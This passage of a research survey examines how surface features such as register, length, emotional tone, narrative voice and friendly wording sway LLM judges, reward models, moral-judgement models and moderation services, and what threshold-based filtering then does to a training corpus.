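where $v$ is the direction for one type of edit and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding $v$ while the judge read an unedited answer lowered the score as if the edit were there. Subtracting it while the judge read an edited answer brought the score most of the way back. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

This is good evidence that the directions can control the score, but the researchers don't claim that the judge normally produces its biased scores this way. They estimated the directions only from answers whose scores had changed by at least 2 points, so each direction may partly represent "give a lower score" rather than a particular cue. A swap test suggests that the directions mix the two. Using the direction for a different type of edit was about half as effective as using the matching one, but still about three to four times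 as effective as using a random direction.

A simple formula based on the directions also predicted which edited answers would lose at least a point. On three benchmarks held out of training, it correctly ranked pairs of affected and unaffected answers 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A developer whose scorer is an open model could use the same method to flag documents for a second opinion, but would have to refit the formula for each new scorer.

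### From chatbot answers to web pages

A value scorer usually reads one page at a time. Tripathi and colleagues found that such scoring is less sensitive to style than pairwise comparison, so the drop from 97% to 30% is a poor guide to how far an emotional page's score would fall. Llama-3.1-8B's single-answer ratings are closer to what a value scorer does. The prompts printed in the paper even leave out the question, although its formal description of the task includes it. But those ratings measure the quality of short benchmark answers.

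Whether emotion is appropriate also depends on the setting. Sadness or anger is out of place in a maths answer about the price of a red car, and a judge may mark the answer down partly for that reason. Grief belongs in an obituary, and anger may belong in a victim's account of abuse. If value scorers also gave neutral prose higher scores, a filter would tend to remove first-hand accounts of suffering and keep detached summaries, but tests on maths answers cannot establish that they do.

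Length can also affect scores because many scorers process only part of a page. The German classifiers used only the first 1,024 tokens. Suppose the passage that reveals a page's values begins at token 700, and padding makes the text before it 2.8 times as long, as in Soumik's expansions. The passage then begins at token 1,960, beyond the classifier's cut-off. The score could change a lot even if the classifier didn't otherwise respond to length. A padding test for document scorers would therefore need to use whole pages, first with the scorer's usual cut-off and then without it, to separate the effect of length itself from the effect of missing text.

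## Rewriting the style of a text while keeping its content

Padding a document only adds text, but register, tone and polish affect every sentence, so testing these features requires rewriting the whole document. A counterfactual rewrite changes one feature of a text and aims to keep everything else the same. If nothing else changes and the scorer gives the two versions different scores, that feature caused the difference.

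No number of ordinary scores can replace this comparison. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simple case in which a panel of judges responds to both the quality of a text and a surface feature. Swapping the roles of quality and the surface feature leaves the pattern of scores unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from the scores alone which is which.

Let $Y(1)$ be a document with the feature and $Y(0)$ the same document without it. The average effect of the feature on the scorer $R$ is

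$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))\right].$$

A real corpus contains only one of the two versions, so somebody has to write the other. The four passages about Dana were short enough to write by hand. For thousands of documents, researchers use a language model, which usually changes other things besides the style.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) show in *RATE* that a rewrite can mislead by changing more than the intended feature. They took film reviews that begin with a vowel, misspelled 30% of the words, and had GPT-4o make each review begin with a consonant without changing anything else. In one review, GPT-4o dropped the opening "It was" but also corrected every typo, and a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who trusted that rewrite would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes reviews for beginning with a vowel.

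Their method, RATE, rewrites the text a second time. To measure the effect of formal register on a formal text, a researcher would:

1. ask a language model to make the text informal and change nothing else;
2. ask it to make the result formal again and change nothing else;
3. score both rewrites and subtract the informal score from the restored formal score.

The calculation compares the scores of two rewrites and leaves out the original's score. The rewriter's habits, such as fixing typos, affect both texts and so tend to cancel out. When GPT-4o rewrote the film review to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, which gives the correct effect of zero.

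Suppose a formal original scores 7.0, its informal rewrite 5.5, and the restored formal version 6.6. The single-rewrite estimate of formality's effect is $7.0 - 5.5 = 1.5$ points, and the double-rewrite estimate is $6.6 - 5.5 = 1.1$. The 0.4 gap between the estimates is the difference between two formal versions, so formality can't explain it. The rewriter may have dropped a vivid detail on the first pass that it couldn't put back on the second.

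For the full estimator, let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$, with 1 for formal and 0 for informal. The estimates for the $n_1$ formal originals and the $n_0$ informal originals are

$$\hat\tau_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\hat\tau_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

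The overall effect is the average of the two group estimates, weighted by the number of texts in each group. The two estimates can differ a lot. A developer who worries that a filter is rejecting good informal pages needs $\hat\tau_0$, which measures how much a formal style would raise those pages' scores.

### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects follow the same pattern in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature. If so, the side effects cancel on average. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that they always hold.

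The first assumption is doubtful for register. Suppose GPT-4o tends to add a sentence of justification when it makes a text formal, but not when it makes one informal. If the scorer gives 0.3 points for that sentence, the true effect of formality in the example above would be 0.8, but the double rewrite would still give an estimate of 1.1.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on two effects that they could be fairly sure were close to zero. The first was the effect of a review's first letter. They misspelled words in the reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the single rewrite produced a growing false effect, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. This test favors the method, since GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has to change. The second was the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. The double rewrite stayed near zero even when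 they selected reviews so that all the long ones were positive and all the short ones negative. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about 60 dollars, so the method is affordable for a sample of web pages.

### Length and sentiment in reward models

The researchers applied the method to several leading reward models. For comparison, they also used the usual approach, which subtracts the average score of texts without a feature from the average score of texts with it. The double rewrite gave much smaller effects than the usual approach for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger effects for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the usual approach.

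Eight randomly chosen answers from a Reddit forum, printed with their scores, show how even a single rewrite can produce the artefact. One answer, about shooter games, begins in careless lower case and scores 0.1167. GPT-4o's longer version scores 0.1546, and its shortened version of that rewrite scores 0.1474. The estimated effect of length is therefore about 0.038 with the single rewrite and about 0.007 with the double rewrite. Averaged over all eight answers, the figures are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight texts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but in this sample most of the apparent effect of length came from GPT-4o tidying the prose.

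The result for sentiment is harder to interpret because the rewrites often changed what the text claimed. In one chatbot answer, a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do became a list of what it is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. A reward model should give that answer a lower score, because it no longer answers the question. The second rewrite restored both the meaning and the positive tone, and the score rose to 0.109. Double rewriting removes side effects that remain after the second rewrite, such as corrected typos, but not a change of meaning that reverses whenever the tone does.

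### Finding features that nobody chose to test

RATE can only test features that a researcher has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose them. The model reads two answers to the same question that a reward model scored differently, and names specific behaviours that might explain the gap. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposed behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

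Testing in both directions gives some of the same protection as a double rewrite. A rewriter that always tidies the text would tend to raise both scores, so the proposal would fail the removal test. But the test checks only the direction of each change, so it can't show how much of a gain came from the behaviour rather than the tidying.

For one reward model, 48% of proposals from the best version of the explainer passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If a rise or fall of any size counted and scores moved at random, about 25% would pass.

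He and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer. These include padding, overly assertive wording and a "polished prestige style", which they illustrate by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". They later used rewrites like this to retrain the reward models.

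They also made the edits cleaner by having a model first copy out the exact words that show the behaviour. The rewriter then changed only the text around those words where possible. This raised the average quality rating for removals from 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, compared with simply asking for the change. However, the main judge of quality was GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the edits, and the second judge came from the same developer.

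These findings don't establish how large such effects are for a typical scorer. Shin and Sala report one estimate, based on answers that GPT-4 had rewritten with rich formatting or added references. The average score from a panel of model judges moved up or down by a mean of about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale for formatting and 0.3 for references. Some of the rewrites also rephrased or expanded the answer.

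### Two grading studies that disagree

Two 2026 studies tested whether language models can grade content without style affecting the grade, and their results seem to conflict. In both, the model grades one text at a time, as a document value scorer does.

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essay questions. They altered each one in three ways: with grammar and spelling errors, in informal language, and with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. One informal maths answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models marked every answer from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise informal language or writing style. The models still gave lower marks to every kind of altered essay, but the changes had little effect in mathematics and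 almost none in programming.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 real answers to a test in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation. The test covers personal and professional skills, including social and ethical responsibility, so its scores are closer to value scores than essay marks are. Padding, simpler vocabulary and even heavy misspelling had little effect on their automatic system's scores, which range from 1 to 5.

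The table expresses the changes as a share of each scale's full range, so that the two studies are easier to compare.

| Edit | Scorer | Change in score | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language in essays | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.90 | 21% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.20 | 13% |
| Non-native phrasing in essays | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.35 | 15% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.90 | 10% |
| Grammar and spelling errors in essays | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.60 | 7% |
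| | Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.30 | 3% |
| Much simpler words and sentences | GPT-5 system | −0.22 | 6% |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | GPT-5 system | −0.13 | 3% |
| Padding that restates the scenario | GPT-5 system | +0.01 | 0% |

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Errors had a fairly small effect in both. The large penalties were for informal and non-native language, which Walsh and Ivan didn't test. Their simplest versions use short words and sentences but are still correct standard English.

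The published effect sizes also exaggerate the contrast. Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays, while Walsh and Ivan report 0.19 for the simplest wording. The first figure is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The second appears to be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which is usually larger.

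Some of the disagreement is probably real, and the task is one of several plausible causes. Many teachers would consider a suitable register part of a good essay, so "ignore style" is harder to follow for an essay than for a question about managing a disagreement. Converting an essay to slang can also weaken its argument, and Jadhav and colleagues describe no independent check that the content stayed the same.

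Another possible cause is how each system produces a score. Llama and Qwen gave an overall mark in one step, using a general rubric. In the other system, GPT-5 models check for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression then turns the results into a score. Walsh and Ivan built this system using human ratings of 26,571 answers, and designed it to reward the skills being tested rather than the writing. The GPT-5 models are also newer and more capable than Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Running the same informal answers through both systems, with the same models in each, would separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

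A scorer can also be unaffected by style because it responds to very little. In mathematics, Llama and Qwen gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and their marks had almost no correlation with the researchers' own, so the small effect of style there is little evidence that they judge content over style. Walsh and Ivan ruled out this explanation for their system by pairing answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one.

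One of their edits, the closest to moral vocabulary, did raise scores. Adding a stock sentence about acting in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" increased the average from 3.11 to 3.28. The sentence gives some indication of how the student would behave, so some credit may be fair, but a student can add it to any answer without thinking about the situation.

Both authors work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. Most document value scorers are built more like the essay graders, so the penalties for informal language probably better indicate what could happen to forum posts and personal blogs in a value-scored corpus.

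### When a change of style changes the substance

All of these tests assume that someone can change the style of a text without changing its substance. This assumption is a particular problem for value scores, because people's writing style carries some information about their moral concerns.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict people's answers to questionnaires about their personality or moral concerns from texts those people had written. They then had three language models polish the texts and ran the same classifiers on the results. The average F1 score fell from 0.640 to 0.578 for moral concerns and from 0.658 to 0.602 for personality. Random guessing would have scored 0.521 and 0.514, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing for moral concerns and about two-fifths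 for personality.

Some of this loss may occur because the classifiers never saw polished text during training, not because the information is missing. The study also counts some associations with individual words as lost even though they barely changed. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, for example, fell only from 0.075 to 0.060.

The classifiers also erred in a consistent direction after polishing, more often predicting that an author had strong moral concerns and less often that the author was high in empathy. If a value scorer reacted in the same way, a researcher couldn't easily tell whether the polish had biased the score or changed what the text expressed. Experiments that reword moral dilemmas face the same difficulty.

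One of the printed examples shows how a style edit can change what a reader takes from a text. In the original, a narrator strapped to a chair describes the dull creak of the straps "each time I jerked against them". In the academic version, the straps squeak "during attempted movement". The facts are almost the same, but the academic version barely conveys that a person is struggling. A scorer rating the passage for compassion might reasonably give the two versions different scores.

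Even small corrections can change an argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that America may not be ready for the cars because their benefits don't outweigh their drawbacks. When asked only to correct the grammar, a Claude Haiku model reversed the reason but kept the conclusion, so the essay now said that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits but America still isn't ready. When asked for minimal edits, the models still used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives. However, the models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led them to change more than the instruction allowed.

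*CLEAR* (2025) found that language models made most argumentative texts shorter and more neutral in tone without changing their meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, found more positive and more negative words after revision. The two studies used different tasks and texts, and they also checked meaning differently. *CLEAR* relied on standard automatic measures, which can easily miss one reversed clause in a long essay. Sourati and colleagues also used an automatic measure, and 87% of their rewrites had a similarity above 0.95 to the original, even though the classifiers did clearly worse on them.

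### Checks for a rewrite

These problems suggest several checks before anyone treats a score change as evidence of a shortcut:

- The feature has to make sense for the text. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".
- People should compare the two versions without knowing the scores, and say whether the text still reports, argues and endorses the same things. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers did this for 282 rewritten scientific claims.
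- A program should count what wasn't supposed to change, such as length, spelling errors, pronouns and moral words.
- The restored version should score about the same as the original. A gap means that the rewriter changed something else, although a small gap doesn't prove that it changed nothing.
- The researcher should score some unchanged texts twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did, to see how much scores vary by chance.
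- The rewriter and the scorer should be different models, because a judge may prefer its own style of writing.

Some features can be changed without a language model. Walsh and Ivan used a program to insert random spelling errors, which can't reverse an argument the way a careless rewrite can. This works for typos and formatting, but not for register or tone.

### Whether scorers prefer machine-polished prose

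No one appears to have published a test of whether document value scorers prefer prose that a language model has written or polished. Comparing machine-written documents with human ones wouldn't answer the question, because they differ in too many ways. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of model reviewers, found that research papers written by language models were shorter than human ones, with shorter sentences and paragraphs and a more varied vocabulary.

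RATE's data allow a rough test of whether the rewriter's prose affects scores, because rewriting a text twice restores the chosen feature but leaves the text in the rewriter's prose. Six of the eight Reddit answers scored higher after the double rewrite than before it. The average gain was about 0.008, four times the effect of length in the same sample. But only four of ten chatbot answers scored higher after their sentiment was changed and then changed back. The Reddit answers may have had more room for improvement, and changing sentiment twice sometimes produced strange sentences.

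The scoring system that Walsh and Ivan tested showed no clear bias for or against machine prose. The students' own answers had an average score of 3.11 at a grade 10.5 reading level. GPT-5 mini's rewrites averaged 3.08 at grade 8.6 and 3.22 at grade 13.2, so a rewrite at the students' level would probably have scored about 3.14. The scorer and the rewriter came from the same model family, which should have made a bias toward machine prose more likely.

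People sometimes like machine-polished prose too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions improved by a language model and tended to prefer the improved versions for clarity and excitement. They disagreed about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the machine version. A developer who checked a value scorer against readers like these could therefore get different results depending on which readers took part.

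## Experiments on moral judgement: changed wording and changed meaning

A scorer that responds to very little, like the models that marked maths answers, also holds steady when only the style changes. To expose it, researchers need a second test that changes the meaning and keeps most of the wording. If $p(y)$ is again the true standing of a text and $R(y)$ the scorer's verdict, a scorer fails this second test on texts $y$ and $y'$ if

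$$R(y) \approx R(y') \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) \neq p(y').$$

Swapping Dana's honest sentence for the dishonest one is a test of this kind.

Researchers have run both kinds of test on language models that judge short moral scenarios. Unlike essay graders and most chatbot judges, these models judge whether conduct is right or wrong, though they aren't document value scorers.

### A few letters that reverse the meaning

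In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because the models' training data contained similar wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, they edited 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning but keep most of the words. For example, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him".

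In the US, 374 people rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR rated both sets. CENTAUR is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The instructions for both people and models included a warning that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that the surprising words weren't errors.

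| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. The edits changed people's ratings much more than the models':

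| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and edited ratings | Correlation with people on edited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

A rater who agreed perfectly with people on the original scenarios but overlooked every edit would get 0.54 in the last column. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did no better. Llama and CENTAUR did slightly better, but with only 30 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

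Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. The evidence is strong for the two GPT models. For Llama and CENTAUR, the correlation between original and edited ratings wasn't significantly higher than people's after correction for multiple tests, although in a separate regression both models responded to the edits differently from people.

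People's ratings aren't a perfect standard here either. Some of the edited scenarios are close to nonsense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed widely about many of them. They also rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" at 1.76 on average, which is on the ethical side of the scale, so some of them probably missed the changed word too.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) avoids bizarre scenarios and has models rate a doctor's motives. One version adds that the doctor wanted to harm a colleague, another that the doctor did not want to, and a third that the events happened on a Tuesday afternoon. The first two additions both contain the word "harm", so a model that reacted only to that word would rate them alike. The third shows how much any extra sentence changes the ratings.

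Nobody appears to have published a reply to Schröder and colleagues or repeated their test on newer models, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes. The result still matters for existing corpora because Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label web pages for safety. Changing one word rarely reverses the meaning of a thousand-word page, so errors as stark as the one about the beard should be less common in page labels. But a short phrase often shows whether a writer endorses or rejects what the rest of the page describes, and a scorer with this weakness could miss it.

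### The same dispute in other words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the opposite test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum where Nguyen and colleagues tried out the moral dictionaries, and used a Gemini model to edit each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

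| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail added, altered or removed | A remark about warm weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive sentence | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without Reddit terms | "AITA" becomes "Am I at fault" | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | The narrator becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

Two people read 100 of the edited posts and agreed that the core conflict was intact in all of them, though one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) instead checked rewritten dilemmas with an automatic similarity score, which averaged 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. A rewrite that changed "to shame him" to "to shave him" would probably also pass that check, despite the different meaning.

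The researchers treat the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits as noise, because the models' three runs on each unedited post failed to agree for 8.3% of posts. But they ran each edited post only once and compared that verdict with the majority of the three. If a model wavers between two verdicts and gives the rarer one with probability $p$, three runs fail to agree with probability $3p(1-p)$, but a fourth run differs from their majority only a third to two-thirds as often. Noise alone would therefore change about 3 to 6% of verdicts, so trivial edits probably had a small effect. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts.

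Persuasive sentences had more predictable effects. When narrators added that other people blamed them, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. Narrators' attempts to defend themselves backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one post, the narrator questions a girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

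This may not be a shortcut, because other people's opinions are some evidence, though weak, of who was at fault, and the edit to the tea post also removed a sign that the narrator was open to criticism. Web pages raise a similar difficulty, because a writer's insistence on being right reveals something about their attitude as well as setting the tone.

### Whether a change of narrator is irrelevant

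The high rates of changed verdicts for retellings may not come from narrative voice alone, because the experiment changed several things at once. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version mainly removed Reddit terms, yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts. Third-person retellings changed only 6 percentage points more, and they were written under instructions to use "clear and neutral language", which altered the register too. The models also received a different question and different answer labels for each type of retelling. The researchers also left out the second rewrite that can cancel a rewriter's side effects.

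Changing only the prompt can have a comparable effect. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, which precedes the conversation, changed 22.5%. The 100 posts tested had equal numbers of each verdict, so they included more close calls than the full collection. A document scorer uses one prompt for every page, so changing the prompt wouldn't favour one style of page over another, but it could change how many pages pass a fixed threshold.

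The retellings also moved about 8% of all verdicts towards blaming the narrator and about 5% towards clearing them. Because these changes largely cancel out, they would affect the make-up of a corpus less than one might expect from a 24% flip rate, although a filter could still make the wrong decision about many individual pages.

A change of narrator could be relevant to a moral verdict even if the same people still do the same things to each other. A first-person account is testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome, so a reader may reasonably trust it less than a neutral report. It can also reveal remorse or contempt that a neutral retelling removes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can change how much agency and intention the characters seem to have.

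The case for treating narrative voice as relevant is stronger for document value scores, because they depend on what a page endorses. "I wrote five in the chart and nobody ever found out" could be a boast, while "Dana wrote five in the chart and nobody ever found out" could be a plain report of wrongdoing. A scorer that always gave the two sentences the same score would miss a difference in substance. A fair test of narrative voice on web pages would make the writer's attitude equally explicit in both versions.

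Forced choices may also make moral judgements look less stable than numerical scores would. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families about moral dilemmas, using many logically equivalent versions of each question. On a scale from −1 to 1, the judgements derived from numerical ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions. For yes/no questions, bias from the form of the question reached 0.91 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. This was mostly because the model favoured "no" whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed.

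This is a good reason to ask for a score from 0 to 5 instead of a verdict. But Huang varied only the question, so the results don't show whether the ratings would stay stable if the text itself changed.

### Emotional passages unrelated to the case

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated passage before the moral question without changing the question itself. The passages were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

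Some scenarios had an obviously right answer, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In these scenarios, adding an unpleasant passage lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action by 30 percentage points. Most of this drop came from adding an irrelevant passage of any kind, because unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any model.

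Emotion mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 53 points higher after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. On 250 longer posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the passages still changed the probability of a verdict by up to 28 points on average, but the direction differed between models. GPT-4.1's answers generally changed least. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and they made Gemma and Llama more sensitive.

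These results suggest that unrelated material on a web page, such as adverts, menus and reader comments, could change the score a small model gives to the main article. However, for the Reddit posts and the everyday behaviour, the passage was in the system prompt, outside the text the model was judging, so a sidebar may have a different effect. A test on real pages would also need neutral additions as a control, as Shaw and colleagues had. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the effect of any extra text for an effect of emotion.

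The prompt in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) is a poorer guide to document scoring. It contains a situation, a positive and a negative version of it, and an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". This instruction leads the model to look for a difference, whereas a document scorer gets only one version and no such instruction.

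### Training a model to win moral arguments

Another way to find out what a judge rewards is to train a model on its judgements and see how the model's writing changes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind did this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both competing duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the winning arguments earned a higher reward.

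The researchers tracked 101 features of the writing. Words of necessity, such as "must" and "should", increased most, by about one standard deviation. Sentences became shorter, and words that give reasons or make concessions, such as "because" and "though", became rarer. Similar changes occurred under all five theories, so they don't reflect a shift towards any one theory. The model even used fewer Kantian terms than before when it argued as a Kantian.

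The judge tended to give higher rewards to arguments with more words of necessity, even among answers to the same prompt. This could mean that it liked the firm tone, or that the firmer arguments were better. Tests on other material give little support to the idea that the model had learned to judge better:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
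| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts a questionable premise in the user's account | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was more consistent, but it was less accurate on fables and accepted users' premises more often. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, made the original model more consistent than the trained one. With these examples, it changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options swapped places, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. Each version of the training ran only once, although the same pattern appeared in two variants of the experiment.

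The model became a less consistent judge after training. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, reversing the order of the two arguments changed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. A Gemma model with about 31 billion parameters changed its preference in roughly 10% of pairs. These figures measure only the effect of order, not of register, and a scorer that reads one page at a time can't make this error.

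The change in register is the more relevant finding for web pages. If a value scorer had the same preference as this judge, it would give higher scores to pages that tell readers what they must do than to pages that weigh reasons, even when the pages that weigh reasons reflect better judgement. But the judge compared the quality of arguments rather than their values, and many web pages don't argue for anything.

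### Hateful text in friendly words

Commercial moderation systems work more like document value scorers, because they score one text at a time for harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of them between March and August 2024: services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw.

The services did worst on implicit hate, which avoids slurs and threats. They missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful examples in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of such texts, compared with between 2% and 28% in Civil Comments, where the hate is more explicit. Models in the German study had similar trouble with implicit demands.

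To find out which words led to the errors, the researchers calculated Shapley values. The method hides different combinations of words from the service and measures how the score changes when a particular word reappears. For word $i$ in a text of $n$ words, its contribution is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ f(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - f(S_{\pi,i}) \right],$$

where $f$ is the service's score, the sum runs over every order $\pi$ in which the words could appear, and $S_{\pi,i}$ contains the words that come before $i$ in that order. Because the number of orders is enormous, researchers estimate the sum from a sample.

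In hateful texts that the services let through, "lucky", "health" and "brave" were among the words that lowered the score most. Two of the researchers then sorted a sample of the errors by cause. Depending on the service, 4 to 9% of the missed hate was due to positive words, 19 to 28% to implicit hate, and 8 to 15% to unfamiliar names for the targeted group. In another 7 to 12% of cases, the researchers thought the text had been wrongly labelled as hateful.

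Positive words are therefore a real but fairly small cause of missed hate. The analysis probably overstates their influence, because it covers only texts that the services misjudged, and any hateful text that passes must contain something that keeps its score low.

The evidence on identity terms is stronger because Hartmann and colleagues tested them directly. They replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities and left the rest of each sentence alone. Substituting "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A service that relies on such words will miss hate that doesn't name its target and flag harmless text that mentions a minority group. Neutral sentences containing identity terms made up 6 to 27% of the false alarms in the sample.

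All five services did comparatively well on Civil Comments, whose texts average 48 words. Longer texts may give a scorer more clues, but these texts were also more explicit, which may be the reason instead. A web page is many times longer and can contain hundreds of friendly words around one hateful claim. A value scorer with the same weaknesses as these services could keep a courteous essay arguing that some people are worth less than others and reject a support forum where gay teenagers describe the insults they hear at school.

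## What surface-driven selection does to a corpus and to the model trained on it

A shortcut affects a corpus because the scorer repeats the same kind of mistake across many pages, whereas one misjudged page among millions has almost no effect. When a score threshold decides which pages to keep, even a mild preference changes the mix of text.

### How a threshold magnifies a correlation

Suppose the score and a surface feature both follow a bell curve and correlate at $r$, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring share $q$ of the corpus. The feature's average in the kept text then rises by

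$$\text{shift} = r\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{q}$$

standard deviations, where $t$ is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean score and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Keeping the top tenth puts $t$ at 1.28, so $\varphi(t)/q$ is $0.1755/0.10 \approx 1.75$. A feature that correlates 0.4 with the score therefore shifts by about 0.7 standard deviations, although it explains only 16% of the variation in scores.

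| Share of corpus kept | Shift in the feature ($r = 0.4$) | Kept pages above the original median |
|---|---|---|
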